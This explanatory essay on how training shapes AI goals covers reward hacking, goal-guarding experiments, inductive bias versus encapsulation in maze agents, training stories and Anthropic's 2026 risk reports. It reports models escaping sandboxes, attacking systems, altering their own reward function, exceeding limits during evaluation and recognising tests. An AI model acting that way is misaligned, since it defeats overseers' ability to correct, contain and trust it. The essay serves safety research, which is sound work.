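According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese trade press article, Anthropic further trained a much more capable model on 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments that allowed reward hacking (earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task properly). In simulations afterwards, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked internal systems and other companies' infrastructure, and altered its own reward function. It had not behaved comparably before this training. The 80 environments were an extreme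 selection, but a review had found reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings in more than 10% of the environments Anthropic was using.

Further reinforcement learning can therefore change a capable model's behaviour in important ways. This counts against assuming that models' dispositions are generally fixed by the time such training begins. It doesn't refute crystallisation, because crystallisation concerns only a model that already seeks reward for the sake of another goal, and the comparison doesn't show whether this model did so beforehand. The comparison also doesn't show whether training replaced a goal or added a habit of taking drastic steps to finish a task.

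To test crystallisation directly, researchers could plant a known long-term goal in several copies of a model and give only some copies information that makes gaming worthwhile. They would then train every copy in an unrelated skill and measure the planted goal before and after. If the goal survived better in the copies with a reason to game, this would support goal-guarding. To test Carlsmith's objection, they could plant the goal in a separate adapter in half the copies and in the ordinary weights in the rest. The adapter would have to be trainable too, since otherwise the goal would survive there automatically.

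### An experiment that varies both properties

A broader experiment could show whether inductive bias and encapsulation are linked in ordinary trained agents. Researchers would train agents with every combination of four training recipes and four architectures. The targets in the recipes could be a red cross alone, a blue diamond followed by a red cross, a red cross followed by a blue diamond, and a new target named in every episode. The architectures could be an ordinary convolutional network, a convolutional network with a penalty on connections, an agent with successor features, and an agent with a built-in planner. With 50 random seeds for each combination, the experiment would need 800 agents. At the 40 minutes per agent that Ramanauskas and Şimşek achieved in their simplified mazes, training would take about 22 days on one graphics processor, though some of these architectures might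 train more slowly.

Two measurements would follow for every agent. The first is its preference, for instance how often it goes to a blue cross over a red ring. For retargetability, researchers would edit the agent to seek a new object and see how much of its original success carries over:

retargetability = (new target after edit − new target before edit) / (old target before edit − new target before edit)

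Each quantity is the share of mazes containing both targets in which the agent reaches that target first. If an agent reached the old target first in 80% of the mazes and the new one first in 20%, and an edit raised the new target's share to 65%, the agent's retargetability would be (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75. Researchers would have to apply the same limit on edits to every agent, such as a maximum number of altered activations, and test each edit on mazes they hadn't used to design it. They should also teach each agent a new skill and check whether its preference changes, because encapsulation includes being able to change the engine without changing the goal.

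The made-up results below would be the clearest sign that bias and encapsulation are independent. Each cell gives the share of choices that favoured shape over colour, then the average retargetability.

| Recipe | Ordinary network | Modular network |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 80%, 0.2 | 80%, 0.7 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 30%, 0.2 | 30%, 0.7 |

Here the recipe affects only the preference, and the architecture affects only retargetability. Real results would probably not separate so cleanly, because architecture is also a source of inductive bias. If the modular networks chose shape only 50% of the time after training on red crosses, an engineer who adopted them to make goals correctable would also change which goals her agents learn.

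Even that result would not show that the two properties are linked within agents, since the architecture might affect each separately. Researchers would also have to compare agents that share a recipe and an architecture and differ only in random seed. If the agents that preferred shape were also easier to retarget, this would suggest a more direct connection. With 50 agents in a group, a correlation weaker than about 0.28 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Pooling the within-group comparisons from all 16 groups would lower this threshold to about 0.07, so the full experiment could rule out all but a weak link of this kind.

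Several existing studies cover part of this design. Brown and Young varied the recipe but not the architecture, and they name other architectures and algorithms as future work. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki varied the architecture instead. Clune and colleagues came close to the structural part of the design with their connection cost and test of how fast networks adapted. But their task had only one correct answer for each input, so it could not reveal a preference between goals.

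For language models, Sheshadri and colleagues combined each hidden behaviour with different ways of planting and concealing it, and measured how often an investigator found the behaviour. A good start would be to repeat the experiment but measure how cleanly each behaviour can be removed, with some of the behaviours stored in the main weights instead of in adapters.

### Training stories

In 2021, Hubinger proposed that developers set out a "training story" with two main parts for each system they build. The training goal describes the mechanism the developers want the trained model to have and explains why that mechanism would be good. The training rationale gives reasons to expect that training will produce it. *I recommend more training rationales*, a forum post inspired by the idea, treats a rationale more loosely and is mainly about the questions a team should ask when weighing a safety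 approach.

For the maze agent, a training goal might be "a planner that looks up its target in one place, where we have written 'cross'". The team would argue that such an agent would navigate well and that they could correct it. A rationale might be that they will train on crosses of every colour, change the target in every episode and use an architecture with a separate input for the target.

A training story thus divides the problem differently from the contrast between bias and encapsulation. The training goal covers both what the agent pursues and how the agent stores it. Inductive bias belongs in the rationale, which has to explain why training will favour both the intended content and the intended structure. In the example, crosses of every colour help with the content, because they stop redness from predicting reward, but a bundle of reflexes that respond to shape would do equally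 well on them. The changing target and the separate input help with the structure.

Writing the two parts separately makes some gaps easier to find. A team might describe an excellent mechanism but have no reason to expect training to produce it, or have good reasons to expect a mechanism that turns out to be unsafe. Good test results alone do not fill either gap, because several mechanisms could produce the same results.

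### What developers' assessments establish

Anthropic's risk reports use a related division. The February *Risk Report* (2026) separated "prior expectations" about Anthropic's models from an assessment of the trained models. The prior expectations were based on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing models that are coherently or subtly misaligned. These are reasons to expect a certain result from training, so they correspond roughly to a training rationale.

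The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the division finer. Anthropic argues there that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers, and gives four supporting claims with different strengths:

| Evidence | How likely is such misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
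| The specific processes that trained these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of the trained models | Unlikely |

Anthropic thus draws a weaker conclusion from what it knows about the specific training processes than from its tests of the finished models. This is consistent with current theory, which cannot yet predict which goal a given training process will produce.

How much the claims strengthen one another depends on whether they could fail for the same reason. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of severe misalignment is 20% before any evidence, and that two pieces of evidence each cut the odds to a quarter. The chance falls to about 1.5% if the two are independent, but only to about 6% if the second just repeats the first. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if someone would have noticed severe misalignment in them, which depends partly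 on tests like those in the current assessment.

Some of those tests have missed serious problems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models being evaluated without their usual cyber safeguards got into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute reported, to failures of operational security and to two alignment issues. The models engaged in motivated reasoning, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In a later analysis, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests of these behaviours, including a hacking exercise whose faulty set-up leaves no permitted solution.

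Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, after the incidents. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The model was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic also extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but says the testing still has limits.

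This is useful evidence about the model's goals in the behavioural sense, because it covers many situations, including ones where obeying the rules means failing the task. But a single audit score can't summarise that behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model reports a test of it on agentic security tasks, without the extra safeguards used in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate tasks most often but refused malicious requests least often.

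Behavioural results are also weaker evidence if a model can recognise a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A good audit score would then describe how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

Assessing one finished model can establish little about inductive bias, because the model is the result of a single training run. Comparing models is more informative. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has decreased across its released models and suspects that changes to its training environments caused this. It offers some evidence but could not identify a single root cause of the incidents. Successive models usually differ in many ways, so attributing an improvement to one change would require a controlled comparison.

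A behavioural audit does not directly establish anything about encapsulation. None of the eight main claims in the August report is about how far a model's goals could be changed without changing its skills. The closest is a separate claim that misalignment appearing only in certain contexts has low expected harm. Anthropic lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. If a model's goals are diffuse, that limitation matters more, and correcting the model in one context may not correct it in others.

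Outside checks have not filled these gaps. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before release but concentrated on its ability to speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report and call their review relatively lightweight, so they could test Anthropic's reasoning but not independently confirm how the models behave.

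Anthropic's overall judgement, which it repeated for Opus 5.5, is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. It bases this partly on what its models pursue, but it also argues in the August report that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if some were misaligned. Such a safety case can succeed without settling which goals training produced or how separable they are, as long as the models can't evade the safeguards. Anthropic lists the possibility that the models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and the case will depend more on the models' goals as these capabilities grow.
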